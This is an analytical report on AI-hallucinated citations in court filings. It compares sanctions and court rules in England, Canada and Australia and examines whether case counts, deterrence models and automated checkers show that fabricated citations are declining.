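A court can announce a standard quickly. The judges in *Ayinde* did not have to consult anyone, and every lawyer in the country could read the judgment the same day. But they could act only after someone brought them a false citation, and they had neither the time nor the procedure to find out what had gone wrong in Forey's training. A regulator, by contrast, can demand a firm's records, require training and take away a licence.

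The division works only if judges pass on what they find. On 10 April 2025, a week after the hearing before Ritchie, a county court judge learned that Forey had cited nonexistent cases in another matter for the same law centre. He accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and did not refer her. The High Court learned of the incident only because she disclosed it. *Ayinde* makes referral the normal response, which gives regulators a better chance of spotting a repeat offender.

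It has been less successful at producing prompt punishment. *Kumar* was the disciplinary tribunal's first case on AI hallucinations, so in the 14 months after *Ayinde* the tribunal cannot have decided the case of any solicitor referred by a court for them. The SRA can impose lesser penalties itself and may have done so, but other lawyers had not yet seen a court referral lead to a tribunal penalty.

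Kumar filed his defence in 2026 and was struck off that August. His case moved quickly partly because the SRA was his opponent and the false citations were already in front of the tribunal. A case like Forey's involves some delay because investigators must establish who knew what, who was supervising and what was on a deleted list, questions that the High Court could not answer.

Referral can still deter before it leads to a penalty, but judges imposed the fastest sanctions in *Ayinde*. Ritchie ordered the £2,000 payments 58 days after the council's first letter, and the High Court publicly named the lawyers two months later. Those judgments probably did more to deter misuse in the first year than anything the regulators did with the referrals.

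## Canada and Australia: rules that were in force before the misconduct

Ontario has required lawyers to certify the authorities in their written arguments since December 2024, about eighteen months before Florida's citation rule took effect. Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court, which mainly hears immigration cases and other challenges to federal decisions, has asked filers to declare AI use. In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria published AI guidelines in 2024, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales set binding rules in 2025. Filers in several of these courts have still cited invented material, and their cases show where rules set in advance fail.

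### Ontario's certificate

Ontario's Rule 4.06.1(2.1) requires every factum (a written legal argument) to include a signed statement that the signer is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited" (reproduced in Sookman, 2025). The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI. The lawyer may authorise someone else to sign.

Ontario's wording is weaker than Florida's in two respects. Florida's signers vouch that the authorities exist, while Ontario's must be "satisfied" that they are real, which a lawyer who trusted a colleague's research could honestly be even if a case was invented. Ontario's text also names only lawyers as signers, although most of the Canadians known to have cited invented cases had no lawyer.

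In *Ko v Li* (2025), Justice Frederick Myers of the Ontario Superior Court explained the rule's purpose to a lawyer who had left out the required certificate. The rule codifies part of an old duty to cite the law honestly, and the committee that wrote the rule hoped that having to sign a certificate would remind lawyers to check the authorities they cite.

### Ko v Li

In *Ko v. Li* (2025), a case in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, Hanna Ko asked the court to set aside a divorce order and remove the trustees of an estate. Her lawyer, Jisuh Lee, argued the motion on 1 May 2025. The opposing parties appeared without lawyers, so nobody on the other side was well placed to notice a bad citation.

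Lee's factum gave web links for four cases on CanLII, a free Canadian legal database. Sookman (2025), in *AI Hallucinations Lawyers*, reprints what Myers found when he followed them. One link led to an error page, another to a dispute over commercial property and a third to a wrongful dismissal case. Myers could not find the cases Lee had cited with those three links in any database. The fourth case was real, but Lee wrote that the court had removed the trustees, when it had kept them and ordered the party attacking them to pay costs.

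Myers asked at the hearing whether AI had prepared the factum. According to his reasons, Lee answered that her office did not usually use it and that she would have to ask her clerk. Five days later he ordered her to show cause why he should not cite her for contempt. That order did not mention the missing certificate, and no one put the omission on record until Myers raised it at the next stage. By then the court had heard argument on the factum and begun contempt proceedings.

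Lee wrote to the court that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge. She apologised, withdrew the factum and promised at least six hours of training in ethics and technology. Myers dropped the contempt proceeding later in May, on condition that she complete the training and not bill her client for the motion. He reasoned that the publicity had already punished Lee and deterred other lawyers far more than a small fine could. He also noted that American courts can sanction lawyers much more readily than Canadian courts can.

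His leniency made sense given the facts he had, but Lee had supplied them. The Law Society of Ontario, which licenses the province's lawyers, opened its own investigation and asked her to name the employee who had used ChatGPT. She refused at first (Mach, 2026, *'Out of character'*) and answered only after the investigator reminded her that the law required it (Thiele, 2026, *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*). She had written the factum herself. She practised alone and had employed no associate since 2020 and no student since the summer of 2024.

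On 30 September 2025 Lee admitted this to Myers in an unsolicited letter. A week later Myers began a second contempt proceeding against her, this time for lying to the court. He referred the prosecution to Ontario's attorney general. In January 2026 the case became *His Majesty the King v Jisuh Lee* to reflect its criminal nature, according to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Ko v. Li* (2026). It was still pending in July, when the Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee's licence for six months and ordered her to pay the regulator C$10,000.

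Lee and the Law Society had jointly proposed the suspension. The tribunal found that she had deceived the court three times in about two weeks, and was more troubled by the lies than by the invented cases. It also considered her clean 30-year record and her continued representation of Ko without pay after legal aid withdrew. According to Thiele, six months is generally the longest suspension the tribunal imposes short of disbarment.

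The suspension came more than 14 months after the hearing. The court had acted within five days, but finding out what had happened required a regulator that could compel answers. The High Court in *Ayinde* divided the work between court and regulator similarly.

Lee told the Law Society that she had not known about hallucinations until Myers confronted her, so having to sign the certificate might have prompted her to open the links. But lawyers have to add the certificate themselves, and a lawyer who doesn't know about the rule will get no reminder from it. A compulsory box on the filing page would reach more of the people the committee had in mind.

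### A second missing certificate

Six months after Myers wrote that publicity had deterred the profession, the lawyer Khalid Parvaiz filed a reply factum in a commercial case before him, again without the certificate. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026) describes what may be "the next generation of AI hallucinations". The cases were real and correctly cited, but seven paragraphs of the factum contained quotations that did not appear in them, including one attributed to the Supreme Court of Canada.

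Parvaiz admitted that his account of the cases was inaccurate and that he had omitted the certificate, but he denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers could not see how anyone could invent seven supportive quotations by misreading a case. In his view, Parvaiz had either used AI and been untruthful about it or made the quotations up himself.

This time Myers sent the decision to the Law Society, in March 2026, rather than start contempt proceedings. He pointed out that a judge cannot examine a lawyer's computer records or cross-examine like a prosecutor. By then the opponents, who had reported the fake quotations, had dropped their request that Parvaiz pay costs personally. His clients had agreed to pay the opponents C$32,747.40 for the motion, and the court did not know whether Parvaiz or his insurer had contributed.

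Even a signed certificate might not have helped. Myers hypothesized that a lawyer could confirm that each case existed without checking the quotations. That lawyer could sign Ontario's certificate in fairly good faith, because the authorities would be authentic even though the quotations were not. The Tenth Circuit's rule addresses this problem by expressly covering quotations.

Anyone looking at either filing could see that its certificate was missing. A clerk or a simple program could catch such an omission without opening any of the cited cases, and ask the filer to supply the certificate. This check would take far less work than verifying citations, and a filer who had skipped the rule would have to either read it or sign something false.

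### Two declarations in a year

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the Canadian Federal Court's revision of its December 2023 notice, requires filers to disclose AI-generated content but only urges them to verify it. If a document prepared for a case includes such content, its first paragraph must say so and may identify the passages. The court promised not to hold a declaration against anyone.

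*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reported in November 2024 that the Federal Court had received only two declarations of AI use, one in English and one in French. The court posted videos explaining the requirement. In the English video, Justice Alan Diner advised filers to ask whether AI was doing work they would once have done themselves or given to a colleague. Filers who asked a chatbot for the leading cases had to declare it, even if they verified every case, but those who used a grammar checker did not.

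Chief Justice Paul Crampton later put the total for 2024 at "only three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, according to National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. The court had counted four or five by the end of May 2025. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) contrast this with a recent meeting of immigration lawyers, where more than half of attendees said they used AI.

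That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. In earlier CBA minutes, an immigration lawyer said that most of the lawyers who had told a recent conference they used AI were probably thinking of work outside court, such as letters supporting visa applications. The figure of 28,000 also seems to count new cases, not documents, since the same minutes record 15,385 electronic submissions in October 2024 alone.

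Compliance was still extremely low on any plausible assumption about how often AI was used. If AI had written part of a document in only 1% of the 28,000 cases, the court should have received about 280 declarations, so four would be a compliance rate of 1.4%. If the share was 10%, the rate was about 0.14%.

Crampton suggested that filers weren't using AI, didn't know about the notice, or were ignoring it. Filers' incentives probably matter too, because he said a declaration might lead the other side to examine each citation much more carefully. Declaring therefore invites scrutiny and brings the filer no benefit. A filer who stays silent is unlikely to be found out unless a citation turns out to be false, so a lawyer who verifies everything can ignore the notice with almost no risk.

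The Federal Court also can't count breaches of its notice, because a document without a declaration may contain no AI text. In Ontario, by contrast, a factum without the certificate breaks the rule whether or not AI was used to write it.

### Hussein and the price of not declaring

The first prominent test was *Hussein v Canada* (2025), an immigration case. Associate Judge Catharine Moore could not find several authorities that the applicants' lawyer had cited. He admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers, only after she had issued four directions. The tool had invented two cases and cited a real one for a point the court had not decided in it, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

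In June 2025 the Federal Court (2025) ordered the lawyer to pay C$100 personally. Moore wrote that "the real issue" was his failure to declare AI use, because a declaration would have warned the court and the government's lawyers to check. She distinguished *Ko v Li* partly because Ontario requires a certificate of authenticity but not disclosure of AI use. She kept the sum low because the lawyer had not charged his clients and because the government had said nothing about the fake cases, even after her directions. She thought the government should not benefit from its silence.

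The main deterrent in the C$100 order was its publication. A lawyer who charges C$300 an hour earns that amount in 20 minutes, which is less time than it would take to read three cases properly.

Later outcomes varied, mostly with how the filer behaved afterwards. Munchang Choi, who represented himself against a former employer, had already learned of the notice from an earlier ruling in his dispute and still filed no declaration. In July 2025 the court removed his motion papers from the file and ordered him to pay C$500 (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute over AI hallucination*). ACTL's *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026), a digest of Canadian rulings, includes two immigration cases from later in 2025. In *Yuehong*, a lawyer who responded to questions about her citations by accusing her opponent of misconduct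 had to pay C$500. In *Turgut*, a lawyer who took full responsibility for citing nonexistent cases paid nothing. The judge had no evidence that the lawyer had used AI, so it was unclear whether he had breached the notice.

Alberta's courts warned about AI in October 2023. In *Reddy v Saroya* (2025), a lawyer's factum cited cases that did not exist. The lawyer said someone else had written it, but the province's Court of Appeal held that whoever's name is on a document is responsible for it. The judges also wrote that people who ignore "clear and unambiguous requirements" should not expect leniency. The eventual costs order was C$17,550, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026), which draws on a Law Times report.

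That was the largest such award in Canada until June 2026, when the Law Society Tribunal ordered Shahryar Mazaheri to pay C$31,150. Mazaheri, a suspended lawyer acting for himself, had used AI to draft motions against his suspension. The tribunal treated his reckless use of AI as a seriously aggravating factor. The award covered the regulator's costs, so its size, like that of an American fee order, partly reflects how much work the opponent did.

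A rule already in force can therefore help a court justify a heavier penalty, even when it failed to prevent the breach. The Federal Court made little use of that advantage in *Hussein*.

### New South Wales and Victoria

Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force since 3 February 2025, treats evidence differently from argument. Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, and the document must state that nobody did. Experts need the court's permission before using it to draft a report. The restrictions are meant to ensure that evidence comes from the witness's own knowledge, which no database can confirm.

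Lawyers and litigants may use generative AI for written submissions, but the author must verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The author must not rely on another AI tool alone for this check. The note also restricts which confidential material people can put into these tools.

The Supreme Court of Victoria published guidelines in May 2024. Under them, lawyers and litigants should understand the limits of the AI tools they use, and using AI does not reduce their duty to be candid with the court. Parties should ordinarily tell each other when AI has helped with a task. The court encourages people without lawyers to state in the document which AI tool they used, and cautions that affidavits should reflect the witness's own knowledge and words.

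| Court | Main requirement for legal argument | Applies without AI? | Can the court see a breach from the document alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario civil courts | Certify that authorities are authentic | Yes | Yes, if the certificate is missing |
| Federal Court of Canada | Declare AI-generated content | No | No |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Verify that citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | No | No |
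| Supreme Court of Victoria | Use AI responsibly and ordinarily disclose it to other parties | No | No |

The New South Wales note rightly requires filers to verify their citations, but for submissions it has the same weakness as the Canadian declaration, because a filer who conceals AI use can leave the verification out. The ban on AI in affidavits is easier to police in one respect. Every affidavit must state that AI was not used, so an omission is obvious, and a filer who includes the statement to hide AI use is lying in a sworn document.

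Victoria's guidelines did not prevent defence lawyers in a murder case from filing submissions that contained invented quotations and nonexistent judgments. A senior barrister apologised to the state's Supreme Court in August 2025. The defence team had checked the first few citations and assumed the rest were accurate. The judge's staff discovered the problem, which delayed the case by a day. Binding rules would have given the judge a clearer breach to point to, but these lawyers already knew that citations needed checking and stopped too early.

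The Federal Court of Australia did not set detailed requirements at first. In April 2025 it announced that it was considering guidelines or a practice note and would consult the profession. In the meantime, it expected people to use AI consistently with their existing duties and to disclose that use if a judge or registrar asked. Disclosure on request takes less work than a general declaration, and it works best when a citation already looks suspicious.

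### Dayal: a year from referral to restriction

The Victorian solicitor in *Dayal* (2024) appeared in July 2024 before the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, a federal court that state guidelines do not bind. In a dispute between a married couple, he gave the judge a list of authorities, but neither she nor her staff could find the cases. He had produced the list with an AI feature in his firm's legal software and had not checked it.

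He apologised without reservation and paid the other side's costs for the wasted hearing. The judge accepted that he was unlikely to do it again, but referred him to the Victorian Legal Services Board in August 2024 because lawyers were increasingly using such tools and the regulator needed to know about the problem.

The board restricted his right to practise in August 2025, about a year after the referral. He could no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and for two years he had to work as a supervised employee, with both him and his supervisor reporting to the board every quarter. Unlike a suspension such as Lee's, which stops a lawyer's income for a time, these conditions let the solicitor keep earning. They also gave him a supervisor who could check his work, which addresses the original mistake more directly.

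He was candid from early on, yet the regulator took nearly as long as Ontario's did with a lawyer who lied. Honesty evidently does little to speed up an investigation. Clients who hired him during that year could have learned of the problem only if he told them or someone linked him to the judgment.

### Counting breaches

These cases show that an advance rule is not enough to stop invented citations. Such rules may still prevent some, but the case reports would not include lawyers who checked their citations because they had read a rule.

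Canada's totals are also inconclusive. Courtready, an access-to-justice organisation whose database InternetUA cites, counted 7 Canadian decisions on AI hallucinations in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. About 81% involved people representing themselves. The increase came after Ontario's certificate took effect, but AI use was also spreading and judges were learning what to look for. The Federal Court also expected about 32,000 immigration cases in 2025, up from roughly 24,000 the year before.

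Comparing provinces has the same problem. Suppose one province has a citation rule and another does not, and each receives 10,000 written arguments a year. Judges in the first catch 20 arguments with invented cases, which is 20% of the true number, and judges in the second catch 10, which is 5%. The true numbers are then 100 and 200. The rule would have halved the misconduct, even though the province with the rule has twice as many known cases. A rule could easily raise the detection rate by prompting judges to open the links, as Myers did.

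Even courts that know about the problem probably miss much of it. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reported in August 2026 on an outside audit of the Federal Court's own decisions. The chief justice said the court would review the cases the audit flagged. Inaccurate citations in a judgment may not come from AI or from a party's filing, but the audit suggests that errors can get past everyone who reads a decision before it is published. In *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, Mach (2026) reported that judges said filings had become cleaner and longer and took more work to verify.

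Ontario's courts could measure the effect of their rule with fairly little effort by checking random samples of factums from before and after December 2024, along with samples from a province that doesn't require a certificate. They could also compare factums that include the certificate with those that omit it, although lawyers who remember the certificate are probably more careful anyway.

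## Have sanctions or rules reduced invented citations?

The best-known public list of court decisions on AI hallucinations includes fewer decisions from each successive quarter of 2026. The decline followed three years of sanctions and came as several court systems adopted citation rules. However, the list includes only cases that judges noticed and wrote about, so it cannot show whether sanctions or rules caused the decline.

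### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the list in April 2025 because he found little data on hallucinations in law. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Demir's figures on court matters come from this list.

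Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The material need not be a citation. In one early entry, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023, two months before *Mata*, over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

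The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not discuss in a decision. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

Each entry is a decision, so *Mata*, with ten fabricated cases by Charlotin's count, adds one entry, as does a filing with a single fabricated case. An entry does not always mean misconduct. In a California case from January 2026, Charlotin records that a nonexistent citation came from the research service Bloomberg Law, and that the judge refused to sanction anyone for an inadvertent error. In a Kansas case from the same month, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two.

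### A rising total and a falling rate

The list grew from 149 entries in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712 that month. By 19 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,203, and Demir counted 1,264 decisions from 2026 among them.

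A running total like this one can hardly fall, so it is a poor measure of the current trend. The quarterly figures that Robert published on 23 November are more informative.

| Period in 2026 | Decisions | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | |
| April to June | 435 | −6% |
| July to September | 376 | −14% |
| October to late November | 117 | Quarter incomplete |

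Charlotin's quarterly figures must count cases by the date courts decided them, not the date they were added to the list. The list had 2,184 entries on 10 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and 2,334 by late November. That is an increase of 150 in about six weeks, more than the 117 cases Charlotin gives for the whole quarter so far.

The total could triple while the rate fell because 2026 began at a very high level. The four figures in the table add up to 1,390, leaving 944 decisions from earlier years. Even if all 944 dated from 2025, that year would have averaged 236 a quarter, far below the 376 in July to September 2026.

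Part of the fall is probably because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The list had 712 decisions in December 2025 and now has 944 from the same period. Some of the extra 232 date from the last weeks of that December, but most must be older decisions that he found late. At least 33 of the 150 entries he added this autumn were from before October. The third quarter of 2026 would match the first if he found another 86 decisions, an increase of 23%. Late finds have been that large before, though the first quarter's figure may grow too. A modest real fall in decisions therefore seems likely, but it is too early to conclude much from the 117.

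Robert describes the figures as a fall in court filings with hallucinations, but a decision can come months after the filing, as in *Mata*. Many of the decisions from summer 2026 must therefore concern papers filed in the spring.

Invented citations show no sign of falling in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee, who keeps a separate tracker, reported 76 entries on 3 September 2026 and 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In February 2025 he knew of two or three cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. His entries include suspected and disputed incidents, and new batches can contain older rulings, so the sudden increase may exaggerate the trend.

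### What else moves the count

An invented case reaches the list only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and a researcher finds the decision. As a hypothetical example, suppose a court system receives 100,000 briefs a year, AI helped write 30% of them, and 5% of those cite an invented case. That makes 1,500 faulty briefs. If someone notices 20% of them, judges write about half of the ones noticed, and a researcher finds two-thirds of the resulting decisions, the researcher counts 100.

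If AI use doubles the next year and the error rate among AI users halves, the count is still 100, even though users have become more careful or their tools have improved. If judges lose interest and write about only a third of the 200 cases instead of half, the count falls to 67 with no change in how people use AI.

All these quantities have probably been changing. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to produce more filings, which would add to the work of checking citations even if each filing became more accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* cautions that AI's effect on the number of state court filings is hard to prove.

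eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, because researchers who had merely become better at searching should have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024 too. This is a good argument about researchers. By Vaquill's count, the list still had only 14 US entries involving lawyers from 2024, almost two years later. It doesn't work for judges, though. A judge who did not look up a citation in 2024 left no decision for anyone to find.

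The count also depends on one man, Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Law that keeping up the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Small changes at the legal databases can affect counts too. A librarian writing for UNC Law Library had set up a Westlaw alert to track decisions that mention hallucinated cases, but it stopped working because Westlaw had changed the wording of its warning to users. Lexis was then changing its own warning too. A researcher who didn't notice the change would have seen the number of new cases drop.

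Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report all AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would give a more complete count of sanctions, but it would still leave out fake citations that no one noticed.

### Lawyers and self-represented litigants

Sanctions and professional rules put much more pressure on lawyers than on people who represent themselves, so a combined count can hide what is happening in each group. Of the 1,345 incidents on the list in April 2026, 509 involved lawyers, 803 involved self-represented litigants and 16 involved judges, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In Lee's tracker, about 64% of entries concern litigants in person, including lawyers acting for themselves, and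 18% concern lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI.

Vaquill counted the US entries that involve lawyers by year.

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

The sanctions of 2023 to 2025 may have stopped some lawyers, but they did not stop this growth. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. Liu and colleagues note that other judges have raised penalties because they concluded that lighter ones had failed to deter lawyers. The judges' conclusion is reasonable but unproven, because AI use was also spreading quickly.

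In a 2025 review for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or small. Such firms may have fewer people to check a draft and less access to legal databases. Many also handle routine cases where nobody else reads the brief closely, which would make their share of undetected cases even higher.

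Self-represented litigants are not subject to professional discipline, and judges tend to treat them gently. Of 50 decisions from mid-January 2026 that Charlotin lists, 28 involve people without a lawyer. Sixteen of those ended in a warning, and only three in a fine or an order to pay costs. By comparison, five of the 21 decisions involving lawyers ended in a warning. New York's state judges also avoided large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If self-represented litigants now submit fewer invented citations, the threat of a heavy penalty is unlikely to be the main reason.

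### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people compare what they gain by breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Applied to court filings, the gain is the cost of the check that a lawyer skips. If *c* is that cost, *p* the chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake, *d* the chance that someone catches it and *F* the penalty, a lawyer who cares only about money checks the brief when

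*p* × *d* × *F* > *c*

In an example with invented numbers, checking a brief costs a lawyer $900, an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fake citation, a fake has a 50% chance of being caught, and the penalty is $5,000. A lawyer who skips the check has a 10% chance of being penalized and so loses $500 on average, which is $400 less than the check costs. The penalty would have to be $9,000 for the average loss to equal the cost of checking.

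If a better AI tool cuts the chance of a fake citation to 0.02, skipping the check costs only $50 on average at a penalty of $5,000, and the break-even penalty rises to $90,000. Better tools therefore weaken the incentive to check, though other changes can restore it.

| | Chance of a fake | Chance of detection | Cost of the check | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | $900 | $9,000 |
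| Better drafting tool | 0.02 | 0.5 | $900 | $90,000 |
| Better detection | 0.2 | 0.9 | $900 | $5,000 |
| Better drafting tool and cheaper check | 0.02 | 0.5 | $90 | $9,000 |

In the model, every lawyer whose invented citation is discovered pays the penalty, but in practice many pay nothing. Vaquill found a dollar figure of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, or 27%, with a median of $3,000. If only 27% had to pay, the starting break-even penalty would rise from $9,000 to about $33,000. This calculation overstates how often lawyers escape punishment, because some of the other cases were still pending and some ended in a disciplinary referral.

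Reputation probably matters more than the fine. Suppose publicity would cost the lawyer $15,000 in lost work on top of the $5,000 fine. With the original tool, skipping the check now costs $2,000 on average, so the lawyer checks every brief. With the better tool, skipping it costs only $200 on average, so the lawyer stops checking. If checks catch every fake, 100 of this lawyer's briefs would contain no invented cases with the original tool and two with the better one.

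That result isn't necessarily bad for society. Checking all 100 briefs would cost $90,000. If each invented case costs the opponent and the court $10,000, the two that get through cost $20,000. The lawyer is right to stop by the test Shavell applies to accidents. Few judges would accept that reasoning, because a fake that nobody catches may decide a case or become part of a precedent, and both harms are hard to price. The comparison still suggests that courts should make checks cheaper before they raise fines to $90,000.

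The model also fails for anyone who doesn't know the risk. A lawyer who believes that a chatbot only retrieves real cases sees no chance of a fake, so the expected penalty is zero however large the fine. Such a lawyer can still learn of the risk from a widely reported sanction, so the number of people who hear about a sanction may matter more than its size.

### What studies of sanctions have found

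Jukka Ruohonen, a computing researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, analysed 719 incidents from Charlotin's list in Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). He found that monthly incidents grew strongly between May 2023 and mid-December 2025, especially in 2025. He also searched the outcome descriptions for set word patterns and found warnings in about 28% of incidents, fines in 19%, dismissals in 2% and no sanction in another 2%. Most of the 51 US fines were below $5,000, and a few were above $20,000.

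Ruohonen concluded that sanctions had been moderate, and the figures support this. He did not test whether larger sanctions reduce later misconduct. He also says the warnings went to lawyers, although most people on the list have no lawyer, so his percentages are a poor guide to what a lawyer can expect.

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) looked at what lawyers did once they knew, or should have known, about an error. From the same list, he reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved US cases involving lawyers and kept only those with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough detail about the lawyer's response. Nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or made further errors after a warning. They were markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted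 the problem.

This agrees with what appeals courts have written. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and wrote that disclosure and an apology might have led to a lighter sanction, according to Vaquill. But Feldman relied on judges' accounts of the lawyers' behaviour, and a judge who has decided on a severe sanction has a reason to stress evasiveness. Lawyers who confessed so early that the judge wrote no decision are missing from the sample, which would make candour look less useful than it is.

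Feldman's findings concern the incentive to confess, not the incentive to check, which leniency towards prompt confessions can weaken.

The timing of the largest sanctions is weak evidence that they deterred invented citations. ComplexDiscovery (2026) put US penalties for fake citations in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, nearly all of it from March, and the number of decisions then fell in the second and third quarters. The monthly split is unreliable, since it gives only $250 for February, when the Fifth and Tenth Circuits alone imposed $3,500, but March still had by far the largest total. However, many of the decisions from April to June must have concerned court papers filed before the March sanctions made the news.

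### Have the tools improved?

Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". The test of ChatGPT versions by Liu and colleagues only partly supports this view, because the share of citations that were hallucinated rose from 1.23% in mid-2024 to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be chance.

Even a small error rate per citation can put fakes in many briefs. If a brief has ten citations and errors are independent, a rate of 1.23% gives a 12% chance of at least one fake, and a rate of 6.57% gives a 49% chance. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones. A model that cites more cases can produce more faulty briefs even if it becomes more accurate per citation. At an error rate of 2.2%, the chance of at least one fake is about 20% with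 ten citations and about 36% with twenty.

GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the test does not cover the models people used during most of 2026. It also measured models without their makers' paid legal products. Charlotin could be right about 2026 even though Liu and colleagues were right that errors had not fallen steadily up to 2025. Someone could largely settle this by repeating the test with this year's free models.

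### Automated citation checking

Automated checks could reduce invented citations by letting filers remove fakes before filing, opponents find them afterwards with little effort, and courts screen every brief as it arrives. In Becker's terms, the first use reduces the effort of checking, and the other two raise the chance of detection.

Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their excerpts from appeal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. With search tools, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Of 132 genuine citations missing from the free database CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

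False alarms will be a bigger problem in real briefs, where fakes are rarer than in the test. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 citations are invented, and a checker finds 9 of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the genuine ones. About 30 of its 39 flags would be false. This is another reason to have a clerk look up flagged citations instead of rejecting briefs automatically.

Demir tested a cheap way to catch misattributed cases, using a second model to check the first. The second was a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of the test passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if the decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4% and the cost rose by about 1%. The check also created more human work, because the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was on the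 list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Self-represented litigants would benefit most from these tools if they had access to them. Liu and colleagues point out that Canadians can look up nearly any recent decision for free on CanLII, while the United States has no equally complete public database. They warn that higher fines without better access could lead people without lawyers to stop using AI.

### Rival explanations

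Five explanations could account for a fall in known cases, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lawyers improve more than self-represented litigants, especially in courts that imposed large penalties |
| Court rules | Filings improve after a rule takes effect, but not in similar courts without one |
| Publicity | Filings improve in many courts at about the same time, starting with people who follow legal news |
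| Better models and tools | Filings improve nearly everywhere, including among self-represented litigants, and invented cases decline more than misattributed ones |
| Changed detection or recording | The count falls, but a random sample of filings shows no improvement |

Court-wide rules can explain very little of the fall so far. Florida's took effect on 15 June 2026, near the end of the second quarter, New York's is optional, and the Tenth Circuit's has not yet taken effect. Most of the decisions on the list also come from other courts. Sanctions could explain more, but they do not obviously explain a fall across the list, because most people on it have no law licence to lose.

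Better AI models best explain why the fall was so broad. They do not explain why Lee's British tracker began adding cases faster over the same months, since lawyers and litigants in London use the same chatbots as those in Chicago. British judges may have started to notice and report a problem that American judges noticed a year earlier. If so, changes in detection are distorting at least one of the two counts, and there is no good reason to assume that only the British count is affected.

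Better models put fewer invented citations in drafts but give lawyers less reason to check, while publicity about sanctions gives them more. The number of invented citations could therefore fall because of better models even as lawyers become more careless.

### A comparison that could separate them

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by checking filings themselves instead of counting decisions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) used this approach in science, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimated that 2025 alone produced at least 146,932 hallucinated references, of which preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction. Because the study checked every paper in its sample, its estimate does not depend on whether an editor noticed the false references.

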